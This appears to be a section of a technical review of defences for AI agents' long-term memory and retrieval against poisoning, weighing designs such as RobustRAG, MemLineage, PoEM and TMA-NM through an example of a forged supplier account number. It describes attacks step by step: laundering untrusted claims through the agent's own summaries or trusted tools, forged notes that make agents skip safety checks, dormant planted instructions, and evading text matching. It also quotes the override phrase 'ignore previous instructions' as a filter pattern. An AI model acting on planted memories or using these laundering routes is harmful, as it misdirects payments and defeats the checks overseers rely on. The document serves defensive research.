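A deployed judge could do the easier job of grouping answers that make the same claim, without deciding which claim is true. That would remove the problem with exact wording. But when only one entry supports a fact, the largest group would usually be the answers that say "I don't know". If the software ignored those, 4471 and 9920 would have one supporting entry each, and the vote would pick the correct one at most about half the time.

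### RobustRAG: separate groups instead of random samples

Answering several times from different entries is older than SMSR. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, presented RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each. As in Levine and Feizi's vote over training data, one bad passage can spoil only one answer.

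RobustRAG needs no judge that knows the truth. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. For short free-text answers, one version extracts the keywords from each answer, counts in how many answers each keyword appears, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers again from the remaining keywords alone. With ten passages in groups of one, a keyword must appear in at least

min(0.2 × n, 3)

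answers, where n is the number of answers that contain any information. If all ten do, the threshold is two, and a single bad passage can't get "9920" through. If only five or fewer do, the threshold is one or less, so "9920" survives alongside "4471". A fact that few passages mention is again poorly protected.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each dataset, with ten passages per question, one of them controlled by the attacker. They could certify that the answer would be correct whatever that passage contained for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. In tests with real attacks, the defence reduced attack success rates to 15% or less, and answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. They needed reference answers to calculate the certified accuracy, but the defence runs without them.

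RobustRAG's guarantee depends on how many of the passages retrieved for one question are bad, regardless of when they were added, and SMSR's certificate has the same form. Sharma argues that RobustRAG can't protect an assistant's memory because it assumes a fixed document collection, whereas a memory store grows with every conversation. But the guarantee doesn't require a fixed collection, and Xiang and colleagues retrieved their passages for RobustRAG with live Google searches. Sharma also objects that a persistent attacker can put a bad entry in every group, but such an attacker defeats random sampling too.

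Separate groups work better than random sampling against small attacks. If the software randomly divided SMSR's 20 entries into five groups of four and took one answer from each, it would make the same number of model calls. One or two bad entries could never affect three of the five answers, so the limit would be zero, compared with 10.4% and 40.2% for random sampling. Three bad entries would land in three different groups 56% of the time (16/19 × 12/18), compared with SMSR's 68.4%. The two methods are about equal with four bad entries, and random sampling is slightly better with five.

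### Other guarantees at retrieval

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) criticise RobustRAG for losing too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or word probabilities. The loss is clearest in longer texts. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the keyword method lowered the quality score of one model's biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, even without an attack.

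ReliabilityRAG uses a contradiction check instead. The model answers from each document separately, and a smaller language model checks every pair of answers for a conflict. The software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict and passes their full text to the model. If two sets tie, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. For the supplier, it would keep three entries with 4471 over one with 9920, but with one entry each, the search ranking would decide. An attacker who words his entry to match the question can often win that tie. The guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the smaller model rarely misjudges a pair.

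*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses subsets of the retrieved texts, but selects one without generating any answers. It computes an embedding for each subset and picks the subset whose embedding is at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of the embeddings. The guarantee requires most subsets to be free of poison. With 20 retrieved texts and subsets of five, this condition is met if two texts are poisoned (55% of subsets are clean) but not if three are (40%).

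In one of their tests, with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the model answered 71% of questions correctly. The proof bounds how far the attacker can shift the embedding of the selected text. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and changing 4471 to 9920 might hardly move the embedding.

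## Signing each entry with its author's key: MemLineage

SMSR's server tags don't show who wrote an entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, propose a memory in which each writer signs entries with a separate key and each entry lists the earlier entries it was derived from. Their May 2026 preprint comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they ran all the tests themselves.

### What the signature covers

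A principal in MemLineage can be a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source. Each registered principal has a key pair for Ed25519, a widely used digital signature scheme. The machine that runs the agent keeps a registry of the public keys. Storing an entry takes four steps:

1. The software builds a record with the entry's text and ID, the writer, the time, a trust level and a random number that it uses only once. The record also contains hashes of the source data and of the model's context at that moment. Finally, it lists the entry's parents, which are the stored entries it derives from, with a weight for each.
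2. The software converts the record to bytes in a fixed format, so that two programs can't encode the same record differently.
3. It signs all these fields with the writer's private key. Nobody can then improve the entry's trust level or delete a parent from the list without invalidating the signature.
4. It adds a hash of the entry's ID and signature to a log.

When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks its signature against the registry and checks that the log contains it. The software drops any entry that fails either check and labels the others with their trust levels before adding them to the context.

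### A log of four entries

The log is a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one hash. Suppose it holds the supplier's real account number, a stranger's email with 9920, the assistant's note about that email, and a colleague's travel preferences. Their hashes are L₁ to L₄. The software hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

A = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

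root = H(A ‖ B)

To prove that the log contains the assistant's note, the software supplies L₄ and A. The checker computes L₃ from the note, combines it with L₄ to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs two supplied hashes for four entries and 20 for a million.

If an attacker deletes the stranger's email from the log to hide where the number came from, A changes, and so does the root. Anyone who kept the old root can detect the deletion. Adding a fifth entry also changes the root, but the software can recompute the old root from the first four hashes to prove that it only added to the log. MemLineage keeps the root on the machine that runs the agent. A company that worries about attackers taking over that machine would have to keep copies of the root elsewhere.

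To delete an entry, the software adds a marker called a tombstone, which names the entry and the reason, and leaves the original hash in the log, so an investigator can see what somebody deleted and when. But the retrieval steps that Ouyang and Hou list don't include a check for tombstones. If someone restored the supplier's old account number from a backup, its signature would verify and its hash would still be in the log.

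### Tracing a note to its sources

Trust levels run from 0 to 3, and higher numbers are less safe: 0 is trusted, 1 is derived from trusted entries, 2 is derived from untrusted ones and 3 is external. A new entry c takes the worst level among its strong parents:

trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

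In the supplier example, the software stores the stranger's email at level 3. The assistant then writes the note "The supplier's account ends in 9920" and signs it with its own key. Because the email was in the context, it becomes a parent of the note. If the email's weight is 1, the note gets level 3 too, even though its signature is valid and its wording is the assistant's own. A summary of the note would inherit the same level. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of such steps, provided every weight in the chain exceeds τ.

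The simplest method is to give everything in the context a weight of 1. This misses no parent that the software knows about, but it also counts items that did not influence the entry. If the finance manager dictates a correct account number while a web page is open in the conversation, an assistant's note of what she said would inherit the page's level.

Alternatively, a second LLM can estimate how much each parent influenced the new entry. These estimates can fall below the threshold as a claim passes through several summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step (0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22). With τ = 0.3, the fifth weight is too low and the chain breaks. When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage gives the entry its best label, trusted, so the stranger's number would be labelled trusted. An attacker who can erase the derivation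 record gets the same result. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rest on an entry without parents, but also blocks a genuine reminder that the user entered directly.

### The gate before a payment

An untrusted entry can still help the agent answer a question. The restriction applies when the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code. The gate finds the entries that supplied the action's details and checks their levels. It also checks the developer's rules on which sources may set each detail, such as a rule that only a trusted bill may set a payment's recipient.

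If the employee asks for help with a payment and the agent proposes sending it to 9920, the gate traces the number to the level 3 note. It can refuse the payment, ask the user, or remove the note from the context and have the agent try again. If a trusted source gives 4471 instead, the gate can also replace just the number.

The gate doesn't depend on a conflict with stored entries, so it also stops a payment based on a false first entry from a stranger's email. It also stops a payment based on a genuine change of bank that arrives by email. Automatically replacing the supplier's new number with the old one could do harm here, because the payment would go to a closed account. If an attacker hijacks a colleague's account and enters 9920 from it, the entry has no untrusted parent and the gate lets the payment through.

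### Tests with scripted attacks

The main tests used scripts instead of an LLM to produce both the attack and the agent's responses, so each test has one fixed outcome. The researchers confirmed this by rerunning the tests 1,000 times.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | False record of experience, signed by the agent | Laundered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
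| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These results show that the software follows its rules and that signatures alone don't stop laundering, but not how often a real attack would get through. The researchers also built two cruder defences for comparison. One gave the agent no memory, which stopped every attack and every legitimate task. The other refused any sensitive action whenever the context contained untrusted text. It allowed none of the 13 legitimate actions where trusted and untrusted text appeared together, while MemLineage's rules for individual details allowed nine.

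In tests with live models, an agent summarised an outside document into memory, and the researchers later checked whether the summary made it send an email. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did, but at these sample sizes the true rates could still be as high as 16% and 28%. GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email, even without a defence.

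Ouyang and Hou also tried the gate on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent's tools return. They first told the agent to trust such data, and all six attacks succeeded, with or without signatures. The gate stopped all six. The agent completed four of the six legitimate tasks when the gate automatically replaced details, and two when the gate only refused. The gate took the trusted bill details from the benchmark's own answers, so the tests didn't show that a company's software could identify them. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, and the derivation graph matters most for such memory.

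The cryptography takes little time. Writing an entry took 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.72, while an LLM call usually takes hundreds of milliseconds. These times don't include the second LLM, which adds a call to every write if the developer uses it to set the weights.

Producing a Merkle proof took 16 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 299 microseconds with 256. The time grew roughly in proportion to the log's size, although Ouyang and Hou say it grows with the logarithm of the size. At that rate, one proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. Storing intermediate hashes such as A and B, instead of recomputing them each time, should avoid this slowdown.

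### A hijacked writer with a valid key

MemLineage assumes that attackers can't use a registered principal's key. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026 preprint) examines what happens when an attacker can. The attacker has taken over a plugin with permission to write to the agent's memory. Through the plugin, the attacker uses the FARMA attack to plant false notes about the agent's past work, such as a note that the agent has already validated a source. The agent reads the note and skips the validation.

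The tests covered three tasks, each with a required safety step: validating a source before adding a medical record, verifying a claim before answering a question, and asking the user before a purchase. An attack counted as successful if the agent performed the step with clean memory but skipped it with poisoned memory. The table gives success rates for forgeries reworded to avoid suspicious phrases, with 300 trials for each model and defence.

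| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| Wording filter (SENTINEL) | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Anomaly detection | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures made no difference because the hijacked plugin signed its false notes with a valid key. According to the paper's text, attacks succeeded 99–100% of the time against signatures on every model, but its table lists 44% for the reworded forgeries on Llama. Rahman and Kim think Llama, the smaller model, often missed what those notes implied. The signatures' failure follows from the assumption that the attacker is allowed to write notes, so it isn't evidence against signatures as protection from outsiders.

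The anomaly detector measured how many words a note shared with the agent's ordinary notes. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could separate them. When Rahman and Kim set the threshold to preserve genuine notes, the detector flagged only 6 of 24 forgeries. They built this detector themselves and acknowledge that one based on embeddings might do better.

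### Checking what the agent actually did

Their remedy, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), ignores the notes and keeps a separate ledger of safety steps. When the agent performs such a step, the trusted code that runs it adds an event with a tag:

mᵢ = HMAC( actionᵢ ‖ subjectᵢ ‖ stepᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁ )

Each tag includes the one before it, so changing an old event invalidates every later tag. When the agent tries to skip a step, PoEM verifies the whole chain and looks for an event with the same action and subject. If it finds none, it makes the agent perform the step.

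A hijacked plugin might write "I have already confirmed the supplier's new account number by phone". The plugin can sign this note, but it can't add a phone confirmation to the ledger, so PoEM would still require one before the payment, however convincing the note is.

None of the 300 reworded attacks on each model succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 1.3% for these tasks. PoEM also blocked an attempt to forge a ledger event without the key and another to reuse an event about a different subject. A simpler version that checked only whether the step had ever happened failed both tests. Each check took about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 events in the ledger.

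PoEM can verify only claims about actions that the trusted code records. It can't verify "The supplier's account ends in 9920", because that claim is about the world, not the agent's actions. If the number is false and leads to an action that requires no check, PoEM doesn't intervene.

An old event can also let the agent skip a confirmation indefinitely. If the company confirmed 4471 last year and the ledger lists only the supplier as the subject, the agent could use that event to skip confirming 9920. Listing both the supplier and the number would prevent this, and Rahman and Kim recommend expiry dates where the facts can change. An attacker who obtains the ledger's key can forge any event.

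### Withdrawn records that still come back

A company that discovers a false entry or a stolen key has to withdraw the affected entries. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, found that research on agents is still weak on memory integrity and on withdrawing permissions.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested in September 2026 what happens to withdrawn records in five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and let an agent choose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the old policy allowed. In some tests they marked the old policy as withdrawn. In others, the system had to work out from plain text about the change what was no longer valid.

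| System | Old policy marked directly | Withdrawals recorded from plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned in all nine scenarios | 4 of 9 |
| mem0 | Withheld by default, returned in all nine with the filter off | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Deleted | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Deleted | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Not possible | 6 of 9, but hidden from the application |

The paper reports a return rate of 81 out of 81 for both Graphiti and unfiltered mem0. This counts nine scenarios with each of nine models, but retrieval doesn't use the models, so there are only nine distinct cases per system. The abstract's statement that no system enforces withdrawal by default is also too broad, because mem0 enforces it when the application marks the record itself.

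On those two configurations, the old policy ranked above its replacement every time, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out withdrawn records before the model received them lowered the rate to zero.

The filter worked less well once an agent had acted on the old policy and saved its decision as a new entry. The researchers wrote 356 such decisions directly into Graphiti and then filtered out the withdrawn policy. The next agent still took the unsafe action 71.6% of the time, because the saved decision counted as current. When Graphiti's software processed the decisions instead, only 22 of 358 remained as current entries, but 19 of those 22 led the next agent to the unsafe action.

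### After a key is stolen

The policies in that study were outdated, not forged, but entries signed with a stolen key raise the same problem. Ouyang and Hou exclude stolen keys from their threat model and describe no recovery procedure. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which concerns signed receipts for agents' actions, offers a rule that also suits memory entries. Items logged before the theft stay valid, those logged after it but before the company revokes the key are suspect, and the software rejects any logged later.

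Suppose a thief copies the finance manager's key on 3 March and the company revokes it on 10 March. On 5 March the thief signs an entry with 9920, and on 6 March the assistant uses it in a note on upcoming payments. The company would have to do the following:

1. Reject everything that the log received under the old key after 10 March. The time inside a signed entry is no help, because the thief can write any date there. Dated copies of the log's root, kept elsewhere, show which entries existed on a given day.
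2. Keep the old public key in the registry for checking entries from before 3 March. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the suspect period has to start at the last time the key was certainly safe.
3. Withhold the manager's entries from 3 to 10 March at retrieval until she has reviewed them and signed the correct ones with her new key.
4. Follow the derivation graph from each suspect entry to the notes based on it, then to the notes based on those, and withhold them too. The assistant's note of 6 March has a valid signature from a key that nobody stole, so revoking the manager's key doesn't affect it.
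5. Check any payments that relied on these entries.

The search in step 4 should include parents with weights below the threshold, since the number may still have come through a weak link. MemLineage also computes and signs a note's trust level when it stores the note. Marking the manager's entry as untrusted doesn't change the levels already signed, so the company would have to recompute them for all later notes.

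### Whose key is it?

In MemLineage, the machine that runs the agent can hold the private keys of both the user and the agent. In one test, the agent summarised an outside document and the software signed the summary as the user. A signature in the user's name may therefore show only that the software had access to the user's key.

*MutMem* (Saidi, August 2026), a design by an independent researcher, likewise gives signing authority to a program. It protects the weight that determines how readily the software retrieves an entry. Without this protection, an attacker with database access could make account number 9920 rank above 4471 without changing either number. MutMem signs each change together with the old and new weights and a link to the previous change. In Saidi's tests, it detected altered weights and signatures, and each signed change took about 5 milliseconds.

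The signer is a system identity called the housekeeper, so the signature shows that MutMem's software approved the change, not that a person did. In a separate poisoning test, the system stored all 500 planted passages with valid provenance. A detector that Saidi had calibrated on the same material then kept them out of the search results.

A signature would show that the finance manager approved an account number only if she controlled the private key herself, for example on a phone or hardware token that the assistant can't operate. The device would have to show her the supplier's name and the full number before she signs, because otherwise the assistant could show her one number and have her sign another. The company would also have to check her identity before adding her public key to the registry, and remove the key when she leaves. It could reserve this procedure for entries that can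 move money or grant access, and let the assistant sign notes about travel preferences with its own key.

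## Untrusted claims that acquire a trusted origin: the TMA-NM study

An assistant writes many of its memory entries itself, so a valid signature on an entry doesn't show where the claim in it came from. MemLineage handles this by tracing each entry to its parents, which works as long as the record of parents is complete. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that attackers can make that record incomplete or misleading. The paper proposes TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), which limits what an entry may do according to the channel through which it arrived. The June 2026 preprint is by one researcher at Ariel University in Israel, who built the defence, the benchmark and the versions of rival defences used in the study.

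### Three forms of laundering

In self-summarisation, the assistant reads a stranger's page that gives 9920 as the supplier's account and saves the number in a note in its own words. The note is an ordinary sentence about an account, so a content check finds nothing suspicious. A derivation record helps only if the software linked the note to the page, and this link can be missing or too weak to count.

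In a trusted-tool echo, the attacker emails a PDF invoice listing account 9920. The company's invoice reader, a tool the assistant trusts, returns "Payee account: 9920". The attacker's account number is now a field in an approved program's output. The derivation record traces it only as far as the tool, unless the software also recorded what the tool was reading.

In manufactured corroboration, the attacker puts 9920 on a web page, in an email and in a shared document. A content check that looks for agreement treats the three matching items as confirmation. A derivation record still works because each item traces back to an outside source. According to the abstract, all three attack forms break or flip the derivation record, but in Louck's own tests the derivation-based defence resisted manufactured corroboration.

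### How often assistants lose the source

Other teams have measured self-summarisation separately. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim directly, and in the other, the same claim comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third party's report. Across seven memory-writing methods and seven models, the software stored the unauthorised claim in 26.0% of cases. It stored the claim with more authority than the source allowed in 17.8% of cases, or about two-thirds of those in which it stored the claim. Only one of the 49 combinations of method and model never gave a claim too much authority, and it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

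Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that memories can misrepresent their source even when few attacks succeed. In one test with a small Qwen model, only 8.3% of attacks led to a harmful action, but 99.0% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or something similar. Asking the model to mention the source in the memory's text didn't make attacks less successful in two synthetic tests, where they still succeeded in 97% and 100% of cases.

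Labels stored separately from the text worked much better. In an end-to-end test, Zhan and colleagues had software predict each memory's authority and save it as a label, and unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%. The share of legitimate tasks completed was 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them. *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, reports that a leak in its own system came through one of the channels Louck describes.

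### Permission fixed on arrival

TMA-NM puts a monitor, a program separate from the LLM, between the agent and its memory. The monitor labels each entry when the agent stores it:

| Where the entry comes from | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Drive an action |
| The assistant's own note | Inform an answer |
| Any other outside source | Nothing by itself, though an answer may mention it with its source |

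Much as in MemLineage, an entry made from several inputs gets the label of the least trusted one, so the assistant's note about the stranger's page counts as untrusted. The monitor labels a tool's output trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every input the assistant passed to it was trusted. The invoice reader's output is untrusted because the PDF was untrusted.

This rule doesn't cover what a tool finds by itself. Suppose the assistant looks up the supplier in a customer database, and a stranger has entered 9920 through a web form that writes to that database. The lookup's only input is the supplier's name, which is trusted, so the output would be trusted as well. To prevent this, the company has to keep the database off the approved list, which means knowing which of its databases strangers can write to.

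To make outside information usable, TMA-NM lets an untrusted value drive an action if two independent trusted principals confirm it. The principals must have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data source. Louck's examples are an internal registry and a bank's confirmation service.

Alternatively, the user can authorise the exact action, which creates a single-use token covering the tool, the value, the amount and the time. If the employee approves £8,000 to account 4471, the software can't use her approval for account 9920, a larger sum or a second payment.

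The monitor also keeps a hash chain of its decisions, so an investigator can detect later changes to the record. In the tests, switching this log off had no effect on attacks or ordinary tasks.

### The decision before a payment

When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor works through these steps:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the account that will receive the money.
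2. Find the retrieved untrusted items that point to this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted principals that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. If the user has authorised this exact action, use up the authorisation and allow it.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

If a payment to 9920 is based on the assistant's note, the monitor refuses it at step 5. Like MemLineage's gate, the monitor also stops a payment based on a false first entry. After a genuine change of bank, the bank might confirm the new number, but the company's register would still list 4471. Because the new number would have only one confirmation, the employee would have to authorise the payment. If an attacker has hijacked a colleague's account, the number arrives through a user channel, so the monitor allows the payment at step 2.

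The same step leaves a gap when an attacker controls a trusted tool. If the attacker changes the number in the supplier register and no outside item mentions 9920, the monitor allows the payment before it counts any confirmations. It therefore never applies the two-principal requirement, which Louck argues limits the damage from one compromised channel. The hijacked plugin that Rahman and Kim tested exploited the same kind of trust in an authorised writer.

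### Three theorems about a small model

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering alone can raise the authority it gives an entry. If D(x) is the authority that defence D gives to entry x, and τ is any sequence of laundering steps, then D is malleable when

D(τ(x)) > D(x) for some x and τ

The proofs use TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and the steps between them, and a program called TLC that checks every state the system can reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirmations. The three theorems are:

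- A gate that relies on content, or on a derivation record that rewording can alter, is insecure. TLC found the sequence: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
- Without labels fixed at the write, the model becomes insecure.
- With those labels and the rule on confirmations, no untrusted item triggers an unauthorised action in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

The first theorem is stated for every gate of this kind, but TLC can check only the rules written into the model. A gate that refuses every action is perfectly secure without origin labels, an exception that SMSR's impossibility theorem also does not account for. The second theorem shows that TMA-NM needs its labels, but other designs may not. For instance, asking the user before every payment would satisfy the same security condition.

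In the third, the model permits an action only when the security condition already holds, so the result is partly built in. TLC also checks that no sequence of writes, paraphrases and confirmations gets around the rule, but it can't show whether real software would apply the rule correctly.

To extend the third theorem to larger systems, Louck uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. TLC confirmed for the small model that every step from a state satisfying the condition leads to another state that satisfies it. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions. For example, a write only fills an empty slot, and a paraphrase changes nothing that the gate reads. A fully mechanical proof remains future work.

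### The benchmark

MEM-INV-Bench covers 12 areas of work, such as payroll and procurement, and actions such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. Louck ran it on eight models from six developers, mostly released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each form of attack had 24 trials per model, or 192 across all eight.

| Defence | Direct attacks succeeding | Laundering attacks succeeding | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
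|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation record | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the existing defences had no effect on laundering, which succeeded in 68% of trials both with them and without a defence. Without a defence, self-summarisation succeeded in 74% of trials, tool echo in 68% and manufactured corroboration in 61%. The derivation record stopped every manufactured corroboration attack but had no effect on the other two types, so the average success rate across all three was 47%.

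The pattern is neat because each defence is a fixed rule, and only whether the model proposes the harmful action varies. The defence that tracks data within one session, modelled on the systems CaMeL and Fides, treats everything in memory as clean, so it gives the same results as no defence. The trust-score rule is described as similar to SuperLocalMemory, but it allows an action if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree, whereas the published SuperLocalMemory scores each agent's past behaviour.

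A separate test with an LLM judge is more informative, because the judge had to assess the laundered entries. Louck varied how suspicious an entry had to look before the judge blocked it. At the strictest setting that kept all legitimate actions, 25.9% of laundering attacks succeeded. Reducing the success rate below 5% meant losing two-thirds of the legitimate actions.

TMA-NM also stopped every attack in two more realistic settings. In one, agents looked up information over several turns, and 61.7% of attacks succeeded without a defence. In the other, the memory system Mem0 rewrote the entries, and half of the attacks succeeded without a defence. Mem0 couldn't change the labels because the monitor kept them in its own record.

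Louck then rebuilt four published attacks. The most successful was *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), in which one crafted email plants an instruction that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic. The attack succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 44% with an LLM judge and never with TMA-NM.

### Does the tested MemLineage match the published one?

The benchmark's derivation defence only partly matches MemLineage. The defence blocks an action only if a supporting entry still links to an untrusted source, and the self-summarisation attack removes that link. By default, MemLineage links a new note to whatever the agent retrieved just before writing it, and this link survived when Ouyang and Hou tested an agent summarising an outside document. The benchmark's attack corresponds to a weakness they acknowledge, where the agent writes a note without naming a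 parent or having just retrieved anything.

Louck also tested a stricter version that refuses to act when the record is inconclusive. Self-summarisation fell from 78% to 0%, but the defence also blocked every legitimate action whose record was inconclusive. Tool echo stayed at 74%, so it is the better-supported criticism of derivation records. But MemLineage has rules for which sources may set a payment's recipient, and the benchmark's version doesn't. Those rules would stop the invoice reader's echo if the company hadn't approved the reader as a source of account numbers.

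A second study, on how attackers word their text, used a derivation defence that differs even more from MemLineage. This defence allowed 24.4% of the most blatant attacks, because an entry correctly traced to an outside source could still trigger an action. MemLineage is designed to refuse such actions. The derivation defence in the main benchmark stopped all direct attacks, so the two studies seem to have tested different rules under the same name.

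The same derivation defence had no effect on Trojan Hippo because it only checked for conflicts with a registry, which had no entry for the attacker's address. Louck also writes that MemLineage never lets legitimate outside information lead to an action, although its gate can prompt the user.

The benchmark therefore shows what happens when derivation links are missing, but not how often MemLineage would lose them.

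### When labels or confirmations are wrong

TMA-NM's guarantee assumes that every channel has the right label. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption on their own defence, which also limits a claim to the authority of its least trusted source and requires user confirmation for risky actions. When they removed 20% of the source labels, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of confirmed legitimate actions went through. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they set 10% of the risk labels too low, 11.2% did. In the last two tests, the share of successful attacks was close to the share of corrupted confirmations or labels.

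The guarantee also assumes that the confirming parties are independent. In Louck's tests with three models, an attacker who controlled one party never succeeded, while one who controlled two succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations reduced that rate to zero. When both parties belonged to the same domain, the monitor counted them as one and blocked the attack, but only because it had a record of their domains. Suppose an employee copies 9920 from the attacker's email into the supplier register, and a payment-checking tool takes its data from the register. The register and the tool would count as independent unless someone had recorded the connection between them.

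The monitor must also identify which entry a value came from. The main benchmark supplied this through its labels, while the study of attack wording relied on matching text. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade text matching. For example, a planted note could say that the account number is ten less than 9930. The model would calculate 9920, which appears in no stored entry, so text matching would find nothing untrusted at step 2. The proposed remedy, left for future work, is a label that stays attached to a value through every calculation.

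A correct origin doesn't show that a permission still applies. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies assistants whose memory distorts permissions without any attacker. In one example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then allows only lunches. A purchasing record later lists the caterer under lunches and refreshments, and the assistant takes this as permission to order refreshments. A monitor might well trust the company's own software, which produced the record, but that software has no right to grant permissions.

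In these tests, agents that updated a structured memory one step at a time carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests on average, compared with 0.8% when the model wrote the memory from the full history at once. TMA-NM wouldn't catch such mistakes if every source involved had a trusted label.

### Answers that trigger no action

TMA-NM doesn't stop untrusted entries from influencing answers. If an employee asks for the supplier's account number, the assistant may reply 9920 and mention that the number came from a web page. She could then pay that account through the bank's website, where the monitor has no control.

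She could also overlook the source and tell the assistant to pay 9920. The number would then be in her own request, and according to Louck, a value from the user's request needs no further confirmation. The stranger's claim would have acquired a trusted origin through the user, which isn't one of the three forms of laundering. Xu and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who trick a real user into confirming an action.

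### How often would the user have to confirm?

The benchmark's 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only those that already had the required confirmations. No legitimate action lacking them went ahead without the user's approval. In a further test, actions with one confirming source always needed the user's approval, while those with two never did. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources are available in everyday work.

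Suppose the accounts department pays 200 invoices a month, and five of them involve new or changed bank details. If the monitor accepts any account number from the supplier register, an employee has to approve at most five payments. But most invoices arrive by email with the account number printed on them, so the number also appears in an untrusted item, and the register counts as only one trusted principal. Applied literally, the published steps would require a second confirmation or the employee's approval for most of the 200 payments.

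Louck says elsewhere in the paper that values from a trusted tool need no approval, which would avoid this, but the published steps don't include that exception. Without it, an attacker could also trigger needless approval requests by emailing the company the correct number.

Neither Louck nor Xu and colleagues tested whether people keep reading such requests carefully. An employee who has approved hundreds of correct payments may approve 9920 without checking it, and her authorisation would still be valid.

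## What memory defences cost in ordinary use

Almost everything an assistant stores is legitimate, so a memory defence mostly screens harmless entries. An attack success rate doesn't measure what happens to them. Sunil and colleagues tested a memory filter that let no poisoned entry through, but it rejected all 23 entries it examined, only two of which the paper counts as poison, and the agent's memory stayed empty. The control in the MemPoison tests that rejected every update also protected the agent, but it was useless for the same reason.

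### Four defences and no attacker

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what defences cost when nobody is attacking. The September preprint uses five long conversations from LoCoMo, cut to 150 turns each, and 255 questions about them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted the memories, answered the questions and ran the defences that need an LLM. Bhowmik ran each of these four defences three times, then all four together:

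- Sanitisation blocks a turn that matches one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- Provenance checking blocks a turn that didn't come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks the model whether each turn looks suspicious.
- The reranker works at retrieval and asks the model whether to trust or drop each of the ten memories found.

The study included no act-time defence, which would check a memory just before the agent acts on it.

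| Defence | Change in correct answers | 95% interval | Extra tokens | Honest items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 points | Includes zero | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Provenance | +0.8 points | Includes zero | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 points | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns |
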